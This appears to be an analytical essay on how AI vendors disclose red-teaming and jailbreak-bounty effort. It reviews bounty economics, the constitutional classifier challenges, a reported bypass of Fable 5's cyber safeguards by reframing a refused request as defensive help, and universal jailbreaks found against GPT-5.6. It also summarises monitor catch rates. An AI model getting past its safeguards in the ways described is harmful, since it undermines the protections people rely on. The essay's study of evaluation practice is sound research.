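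About three quarters of the patched vulnerabilities in each browser came from outside the bounty program. A vendor whose program now receives few or no reports should therefore also disclose what its own staff and other researchers are still finding.

The bounties were good value for the vendors. Network Computing, a trade publication, quotes the researchers' estimate that Chrome's cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team. Most hunters who won anything had won only once, and hunting typically paid less than a full-time job, so many of them probably searched partly for interest or reputation. If so, an unclaimed reward may be slightly more reassuring than the worked example suggests, because such people search for longer than the money alone would justify.

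*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 35 programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, to explain why a bounty needs a steady supply of new hunters. A hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell quickly with each success. To keep the same person searching, a vendor would have to raise its rewards faster than it could afford, so experienced hunters have good reason to move to a new programme where easy flaws remain. Newcomers bring different skills and habits, and can find flaws that earlier hunters missed.

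The number of flaws found rose in proportion to the number of hunters raised to the power of 1.10, so twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many flaws, and ten times as many found about 12.6 times as many. This may be partly because programmes with many easy flaws attract more hunters. Each hunter ran out of finds quickly, but the total showed no sign of levelling off as the number of hunters grew. For red teaming, this suggests that 1,000 hours from 100 people will usually turn up more flaws than 1,000 hours from ten, unless the important flaws take longer to find than most people will spend.

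Maillart and colleagues also found that the rate of discovery fell in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since a programme began. A programme ten times as old therefore received reports at about 40% of the earlier rate. Under Brady and colleagues' 1/t law, the rate would have fallen to 10%. New hunters and changes to the products may each explain part of the difference. Schechter's argument applies once reports have stopped, but in these programmes they only became less frequent. A vendor is therefore more likely to be able to say "one report a month at this price" than "no reports".

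Reports also differ in how much they reduce residual risk. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, points out that a report's value depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the vendor's own staff could repair it. The study uses rediscovery rates to estimate how hard each flaw was to find. A vendor could do the same with jailbreaks if it recorded duplicate reports instead of discarding them.

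### AI bounties in 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that participants attacked agents with prompt injections, and that Gray Swan planned new scenarios each week until 2 November. The models on its public platform have their guardrails on. A human participant has to direct each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. This is a sensible precaution, but many users leave their agents to work unattended, for example answering email overnight.

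The $300,000 pool covers many successful attacks, so it isn't the price of one break. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition, participants shared $171,800 and made over 60,000 successful attempts, or less than $3 per success. A larger pool may attract more and better attackers, but outsiders can't infer the cost of a break from its size. They learn more from the numbers of attempts and successes, which Zou et al. and Dziemian et al. published for the earlier contests.

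After making Fable 5 available again, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. The safeguards it tests do not cover fraud, scams or tricks that reveal the model's system prompt. Anthropic announced the programme without a prize amount or results, so outsiders could not use it to infer the price of a jailbreak. OpenAI's public page on prompt injection mentions financial rewards but not their size or how many people have earned one. The bounty Anthropic ran before Fable 5's release was far more informative because the company published attempts and findings.

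Anthropic plans to grade jailbreaks from 0 to 4 on its draft severity scale. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than the tools they already have gets a 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell today would get a 0 because every scanner already detects it, but it would have received a higher grade when the flaw became public.

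This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but a hunter who spends months on a jailbreak may see its grade fall because a competitor released a more capable model during that time. Reviewers can raise a grade above the calculated level but cannot lower it, which gives hunters some protection. Hunters still have to accept Anthropic's judgement of what existing tools can do, which was also in dispute over the 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1.

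Other companies run bounties that cover many vendors' models. One of them, 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and keeps a catalogue of those that have worked. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

0DIN applied the same kind of test to each model, which makes this a better comparison than three unrelated totals of red-teaming hours. The newer models almost certainly resist known jailbreaks better. But the figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN finished testing. Hunters may also have developed many of the jailbreaks on the older models, which would make the new one look more resistant to new attacks than it is. Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

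### Invitations and secrecy

Some bounties admit only people the organiser has chosen. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails, and the vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. These restrictions make sense because a model without guardrails could help a stranger do real harm, and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the vendor has blocked it.

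But Schechter's lower limit applies to anyone who might break the product, and an invitation-only bounty can support a limit only for people like those invited. Suppose one hunter in 100 knows a trick that works. If the vendor invites 25 hunters at random, the chance that none of them knows it is 78%. With 500 hunters in an open contest, the chance is less than 1%. Vendors choose people for skill, so the true difference is probably smaller, but skilled people who have worked on the same contests may know the same tricks.

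*On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a response by the security firm Trail of Bits to advice on running bounties, argues that an invitation-only programme with guaranteed grants differs little from hiring a consultancy to audit the code. Newcomers also need a reputation to get an invitation, and an invitation to build a reputation. Gray Swan's new platform partly addresses this with beginner challenges and a route for top performers into its paid testing work. Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that shutting out newcomers would exclude the people most likely to find something new.

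Outsiders lose more information when a vendor keeps bounty results secret than when it restricts who can enter. A bounty open to only 25 invited people still gives outsiders some evidence if the vendor publishes that none of them won. Without that result, they can't tell whether nobody claimed the prize or all 25 did. A vendor could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the prize and the number of valid claims without revealing how any attack works.

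### Contractors, institutes and embedded evaluators

Vendors also bring in professional testers. How much outsiders can learn from them depends on what the testers are allowed to see and publish, and on who pays them. The next table compares four arrangements. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Testers | Access | Who pays | Where results appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors | What the contract covers | Anthropic | Anthropic's system cards |
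| UK AISI | Sometimes confidential documents, if the company agrees | UK government | Its own reports and vendors' system cards |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No payment from Anthropic | Its own reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | METR takes no payment | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays |

A contractor that hopes for more work has a reason not to embarrass its client, but it may still report unwelcome findings. Trajectory Labs reported the 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described them in its system card even though it disagreed. However, the vendor decides how much of a contractor's work the public sees.

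Although UK AISI does not need vendors' money, it needs their permission to test a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The absence of a UK AISI finding is therefore not a clean result, since the institute may never have had the chance to test the model.

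Anthropic went further with METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited publication rights.

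Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR comes closer to meeting this standard than a contractor would. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR still relies on their goodwill, because a company that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next.

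Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models, in what it describes as open-ended work using the groups' own methods. In November 2026, it announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, since a report published three months late may describe a model that few customers still use.

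Redactions can also remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

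The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers and that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access, but nobody can repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret.

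Red-teaming results should be easier to publish than evidence about research methods. An evaluator with METR's access could confirm which version the testers attacked, how many campaigns ended in a break, and how the vendor classified the disputed findings. Criminals would learn no method of attack from these facts, and competitors would learn very little about how to train a model.

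## Three AI releases in which stated effort met later tests

Outsiders can check how much a vendor's stated effort was worth if someone else tests the same product, or a similar one, and publishes the result. This has happened, at least roughly, with the filters Anthropic introduced in early 2025, with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and with GPT-5.6 a month later.

### Constitutional classifiers, 2025

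*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two AI filters, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on examples that an AI model generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The paper's main claim was that people had attacked an early version for over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

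The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs, calibrated against participants' self-reports, to estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They published a figure near the bottom of that range, though they warn that the self-reports may have made all these estimates too high.

To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports described one that did, but nine described jailbreaks that got more than six answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes like these, which the headline claim did not mention.

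One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count this as a break because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but if a finished product had the same mistake, users could exploit it.

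In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised system for a week.

| | Prototype bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 (best estimate 4,720) | About 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight, on chemical weapons |
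| Feedback on answers | Usually one retry after grading | Immediate automatic grading |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | For the updated design, 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are still consistent with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 further hours would produce 3.7 on average, so the one that participants found was well within the limit. Using the best estimate of 4,720 hours instead lowers the limit to 2.4, still more than the one found.

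Before the demonstration began, an outsider could have used Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge to calculate a 44% to 55% chance of at least one universal jailbreak in the new test. The range depends on which estimate of the earlier red-teaming hours is used.

But these calculations assume that the two systems were equally hard to break, and the systems differed a lot. The prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could not have sold it. A filter that blocks far less ordinary traffic would normally let more attacks through. In static tests on a sample of prompts from the bounty, however, an improved version of the filters stopped more attacks than the prototype had. Sharma and colleagues cautioned that nobody had written those prompts with the improved version in mind, and the demonstration soon showed that this limitation mattered.

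The demonstration doesn't prove that the revised system was weaker, either. If both systems were equally hard to break and one universal jailbreak turned up in the combined 6,700 hours, there would be a 55% chance of it turning up in the demonstration.

Readers were more likely to make the mistake of combining the best results of both systems. In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues report the 3,000 hours for the prototype and the low refusal rate for the updated design, then conclude that a defence can be both robust and practical. They label the two systems clearly, but their human testing covered only the impractical prototype. They tested the updated design with automated attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the filters.

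Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If successes had arrived at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Participants probably needed several days to build an attack that worked on every question. On the third day, Anthropic also announced cash prizes of up to $20,000, which may have drawn more effort. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could truthfully have reported about 2,600 hours without a universal jailbreak, assuming participants spread their hours evenly.

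Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them. Both are good reasons to expect a real attacker to need longer, but they apply less to someone with the expertise to judge the answers.

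### Claude Fable 5 at release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing", but did not mention that participants had attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, where it also gave a less exact figure for the time. It counted about 100,000 attempts and believed these corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours".

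The conversion implies 36 seconds per attempt. This seems short for a multi-step hacking task, but the 2025 demonstration averaged about 44 seconds per chat interaction. If attempts in the bounty took two minutes each, participants spent over 3,000 hours, and the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks falls from one per 330 hours to one per 1,100. Outsiders who use the 1,000-hour figure depend on this conversion, which Anthropic does not explain.

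Press coverage dropped more of the figure's context. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that internal and external red teams had spent 1,000 hours testing Fable 5, and applied the clean result to biology as well as hacking. The bounty's participants had attacked a different model, and only with hacking tasks.

Other results in the system card were more useful for predicting what happened next. Trajectory Labs had developed an attack against earlier safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The adapted attack made Opus 4.8, with Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. UK AISI was attacking the launch safeguards on Fable 5 itself. By release, it had some success with multi-step tasks and was modifying its attack in ways that might let it complete long ones. It warned against treating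 its times as a measure of robustness, because it had a short testing period and first had to adapt its methods.

Anthropic also forecast that the safeguards would withstand top experts for "several days of continuous attack". A regulator could do more with this forecast than with the 1,000 hours, because it specifies the attacker and how long the defence should last. It also implies that a well-funded group could probably get through in a week or two.

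On release day, an outsider could have expected people to report narrow jailbreaks almost immediately. Bounty participants had found two jailbreaks that each worked on one task. At that rate, another 1,000 hours of similar work would have an 86% chance of producing at least one more, and users of such a popular product could easily put in 1,000 hours within days. A universal jailbreak in the first week was much less likely, but the evidence did not rule it out.

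### The Amazon bypass

Within three days, the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

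In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic cited "thousands of hours in total" of red teaming and repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But it understood the government's concern to be about a narrow bypass, and hours of testing without a universal jailbreak could not show how serious that bypass was. Anthropic therefore also had to argue that the bypass did little harm.

Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the bypass fell within that margin. When it tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and all eight it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic added that applying a standard strict enough to justify recalling Fable 5 over this would halt nearly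 all releases of leading models.

Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then made an ordinary request for defensive help and, after several manual steps, had scripts that tested whether repairs worked. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass at all, because defenders need this kind of help every day. She argued that trying to block it would make the model worse at defence.

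Many of her colleagues agreed. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, writing that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic officials had made a similar argument to the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but the controls went ahead.

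The government published much less of its reasoning. CyberScoop reports that officials thought that if American researchers had got past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. This treats a small bypass as a sign of larger ones. UK AISI's experience gives the argument some support, because its testers had needed only about two days to extend a jailbreak that worked on single questions to some multi-step tasks. But Anthropic had said in advance that narrow jailbreaks would exist, so finding one added little to what the government could already have known.

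Anthropic and Moussouris have the stronger case about what the Amazon report itself showed. Their evidence is weaker on what else the bypass might have unlocked, because the researchers had tried it on flaws that weaker models could also find. Harder tasks would have tested this better. In Anthropic's evaluations without safeguards, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If someone had tried the bypass on those tasks, a success rate near 9% would have supported Anthropic, and a rate near 88% would have supported the government.

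Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. It does so in over 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to this technique, and the classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming. In July, Moussouris objected to what she called "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs stay in the software.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists CAISI among the red teamers of Anthropic's earlier filters, so it also had experience with such systems. But Anthropic gave only CAISI's verdict, without hours, success rates or a list of what CAISI tried.

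### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The parties disagreed about severity and had no common way to measure it. In response, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's scores on the four factors to get a provisional level.

| Factor | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
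|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or as easy to find as if it were |

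Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding points works roughly like multiplying risks. This makes sense because expected harm is a product of how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. It also explains why a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would be at level 0 even if everyone knew about it. Someone who wanted to place it higher would have to show that Fable 5 had done something other tools could not, which the scale alone can't establish.

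Reviewers can still raise the level for other reasons. Anthropic's examples include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. The government could have used the last one to express its worry that a small bypass might grow.

Red-teaming hours are most relevant to discoverability, because a jailbreak that takes experts months to find is less likely to reach criminals. The draft partly loses this information because it also gives the lowest score to any jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret. A technique that took two days to find and one that took two months could both score 0, although a criminal is much more likely to find the first independently. Recording the finder's working time beside the score would solve this.

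Outsiders can infer almost nothing from red-teaming hours about how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities or how broadly it works. A tester could spend 500 hours finding a jailbreak that only reproduces a textbook exercise, or stumble on one within an hour that unlocks everything the model can do.

### What later tests of Fable 5 found

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI later searched for one using its toolkit of known tricks without success. After an early public claim of a jailbreak, Anthropic also reviewed real use and, Kovacs reports, found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Such a review is valuable because it covers real attackers, but Anthropic could count only the misuse that its monitoring detected.

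Jailbreaks for single requests were easier to find, as the release documents had suggested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the first version of Franco's study, appeared a week after the release. It concluded that both models resisted most attacks, but that the overall figures understated the remaining weakness.

Anthropic worded its claim differently for the next model, Fable 5.1, saying in the system card's summary that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the top of the new scale, the statement could be true even if a jailbreak one level lower exists. The detailed results, such as Trajectory Labs' 74 hours without a universal jailbreak, are therefore a better basis for comparing the two models than the summaries.

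### GPT-5.6 and its GPU hours

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Newer chips do more in an hour, so OpenAI converts its total into hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand A100s would need about 29 days to do this.

The number is hard to compare with human effort, but both can be converted into money. Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the search cost $1.4 million, which would also pay for 7,000 hours of expert work at $200 an hour. This compares only their costs, and computation may find very different attacks from those experts would find for the same money.

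Outsiders can't work out the number of attacks from GPU hours, either. If each attack takes ten seconds of chip time, 700,000 hours are enough for 252 million attacks. If each takes an hour because it has to carry a model through a long hacking task, they are enough for only 700,000. OpenAI also used some of the computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, so part of the total probably went into training attackers.

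OpenAI publishes a CyberGym result for the best universal jailbreak it found. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, after fixes | 0% |

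The first two rows are nearly equal, so the jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less capable. The safeguards stopped most of the attack before the fixes and all of it afterwards. This is better reporting than the GPU hours alone, since readers can see what the search achieved and how much the fixes helped.

However, the 0% applies only to that one attack. The system card doesn't report how much of the search OpenAI ran after the fixes or how well the next-best attack worked. If OpenAI had spent another 350,000 GPU hours attacking the repaired system and found nothing, that would be good evidence that the model could resist similar automated attackers.

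UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each set of findings. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and they appeared not to reduce its hacking ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

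As with ChatGPT agent, its testers could read OpenAI's policies and the safety monitor's reasoning. They also saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt, so most real attackers would probably need much longer.

It is unclear why people needed only hours to find jailbreaks that OpenAI had not fixed after a huge automated search. The people may have been more inventive, or the automated attackers may have had less information about the safeguards. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks may have worked only on early versions. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving its automated attackers the information the people had and running them against the same versions.

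OpenAI bases its argument for accepting the remaining risk on the length of serious hacking operations, not on the GPU hours. It says that such an operation takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs a separate jailbreak. Suppose that each turn gets past the safeguards 95% of the time. If a single block ends the operation, only 0.6% of 100-turn operations succeed. But if the attacker can retry a blocked turn, 100 turns take about 105 tries, and the effort hardly rises. So the argument works only if OpenAI also notices the blocked attempts and restricts the account, as it says it may do. An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need a new one for each turn, which is why UK AISI's results matter more than a count of narrow jailbreaks.

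Before the system card appeared, an outsider who knew only about the GPU hours could not have estimated how often attacks would succeed. The record of earlier models was a better guide. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had taken six hours to find one in GPT-5.5. The safest prediction, which would have been correct, was that AISI would break GPT-5.6 too, probably within days.

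The system card also reports, less prominently, that OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk hacking content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. Attackers don't choose their requests from that set, so the monitor may miss a larger or smaller share of them, and other safeguards may stop what it misses. Still, the figure shows that one important layer has gaps, which readers can't learn from the size of the automated search.

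Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, with similar inside access. OpenAI reports that it addressed all their findings before launch, but does not disclose how many there were, how severe they were or how long they took to find.

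## Disclosed effort as a sign of care

In all three releases, the stated effort was a poor guide to what later testers found, but it might still be a sign of how careful the vendor is. A company that puts a lot of effort into attacking its own product may also take care with work outsiders can't see, such as designing safeguards or responding quickly to reported breaks.

### Four reasons to publish the hours

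The first reason is cost. At $200 an hour, 5,000 hours of expert testing cost $1 million, while any vendor can write "we take security seriously" for free.

Second, a low figure is informative even if a high one isn't. If a vendor reports 20 hours without a serious break, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one break every seven hours. The product may be very secure, but 20 hours of testing can't show it. A vendor with such a low figure will probably leave it out, so this argument supports mandatory disclosure more than voluntary disclosure.

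Third, readers need to know how hard testers looked before they can interpret a report that the testers found nothing. The same is true of tests of what a model can do. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A model may score badly on such a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer, so they want developers to describe their efforts to get past refusals.

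Finally, attackers learn little from disclosed hours. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, consider the cost of red teaming "relatively low-risk to release" compared with examples of harmful output. They add that cost figures would help outsiders plan their own tests. But attackers would also learn little from a count of breaks by severity, so the low risk doesn't justify publishing only the hours.

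### When a costly signal reveals quality

The argument that effort shows care has a gap, which economists identified in the job market. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that employers can use education to identify productive workers before seeing their work only if education is easier for those workers to get than for others.

In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit and the other produces 2. Education doesn't change what anyone produces. Getting an amount y of education takes y in money and effort for the first group, but only y/2 for the second. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

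A less productive worker gains from meeting the requirement only if 2 − y* is greater than 1, which means y* is below 1. A more productive worker gains if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, which means y* is below 2. If employers set the requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it. If education cost both groups the same, any requirement would attract both groups or neither, and employers would learn nothing from it.

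Testers charge careless vendors about the same as careful ones, so the hours a vendor discloses may not show which kind it is. Suppose that reporting 5,000 hours brings any vendor $2 million in extra profit before testing costs. The hours cost $1 million, so both kinds of vendor buy them. If customers insisted on 15,000 hours, which cost $3 million, neither kind would buy them.

In practice, extra hours may cost a careful vendor somewhat less if it already employs good testers and owns the tools they need. But a vendor that cares little about what the testers find can hire beginners at $20 an hour and get its 5,000 hours for $100,000, which is less than a careful vendor would pay.

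### Total hours and clean hours

A less secure product may also need more testing. Suppose two vendors each test until they have gone 1,000 hours without a serious break. After each break, the vendor repairs the product and restarts the count. To keep the calculation simple, assume repairs don't change the rate of breaks, λ.

A stretch of T hours is clean with probability e^(−λT), so on average e^(λT) − 1 breaks come before the first clean stretch. Breaks arrive at λ per hour, which makes the expected total

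(e^(λT) − 1) / λ.

| Product | Serious breaks | Expected total hours | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More secure | One per 1,000 hours | 1,700 | $340,000 |
| Less secure | One per 200 hours | 29,500 | $5.9 million |

The vendor of the less secure product can expect to report about 17 times as many hours, so a buyer who took the total as a sign of care would choose the less secure product.

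The clean stretch is a much better signal. If it were worth $2 million in extra profit, the first vendor would pay for it and the second would not, as Spence's condition requires. Good repairs would narrow the cost difference, but they would do so by making the second product safer.

### Nobody checks the count

In Spence's model, employers can see how much education an applicant has, but buyers of AI products must rely on the vendor's own report of its red-teaming hours. Even an honest vendor may not know the figure well. Anthropic, for example, gave a wide range of estimates for the hours spent red-teaming its 2025 filters.

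Reputation could partly make up for this. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas AI companies release models every few months. But a false figure hurts a company's reputation only if outsiders discover that it is false. Outsiders can cast doubt on a claim that a product is robust by breaking the product, but this doesn't show them how long the vendor's testers worked.

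Inventing a total would still be risky for the vendor, because the testers could expose it. They would have less reason to object if the vendor counted generously, for example by including training sessions or nights when a script ran unattended. An outside auditor could settle most such questions by checking timesheets and usage logs.

### When the count becomes a target

If customers or regulators reward vendors for a high number of hours, vendors will look for easy ways to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

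Suppose a vendor has $1 million to spend on testers. It can buy 5,000 hours from experts at $200 an hour or 50,000 hours from beginners at $20. If experts find one serious break per 100 hours and beginners find one per 5,000, the experts will find 50 breaks and the beginners ten. If it hires the beginners, the vendor can advertise ten times as many hours, but it will miss at least 40 of the breaks the experts would have found.

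Rewarding clean hours could make this worse, because the easiest way to get them is to hire testers who find nothing. The vendor could also raise the severity at which it counts something as a break. Clean hours are therefore useful only if readers also know who the testers were and what counted as a break. McCaslin and colleagues mention a case from another industry, in which Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars.

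Vendors so far show little sign of competing to report more human hours. Anthropic reported about a third as many hours for Fable 5 as for its 2025 filters. It had also chosen a figure for the filters near the bottom of its estimated range, which is hard to explain if it was trying to impress people with the total.

If a race did begin, Spence's example suggests that much of the money would be wasted. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs productive workers more and gives employers no new information. Red teaming differs because testers can find real faults in the extra hours, but only if the vendor uses testers who are likely to find some.

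### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues, the best-known critics of how AI companies use red teaming, argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They examined six red-teaming exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and several models at the DEF CON hacker conference) and surveyed 104 research papers.

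All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. This is weak evidence that developers ignore their testers, because Feffer and colleagues searched for public reports, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report on it. They are more convincing when they complain that developers often described their fixes too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether the problem had been solved.

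The study also shows that testers can easily waste hours. Crowd workers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so more complex risks may have gone untested. Two other exercises lasted six to seven months, which is even less informative than a count of hours because it leaves out how many people were working.

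Feffer and colleagues fear that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company reassures people by saying that it tested but doesn't disclose what it found or fixed. But they report that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want developers to publish the resources they used, along with whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what they fixed, and what other tests they ran.

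Their criticism fits OpenAI's public page on prompt injection, which cites "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, better than it fits the most detailed system cards of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish many findings, including some that embarrass them.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works. The team responds with case studies from its own work and argues that red teaming should go beyond standard tests of a model and imitate real attacks on the complete product.

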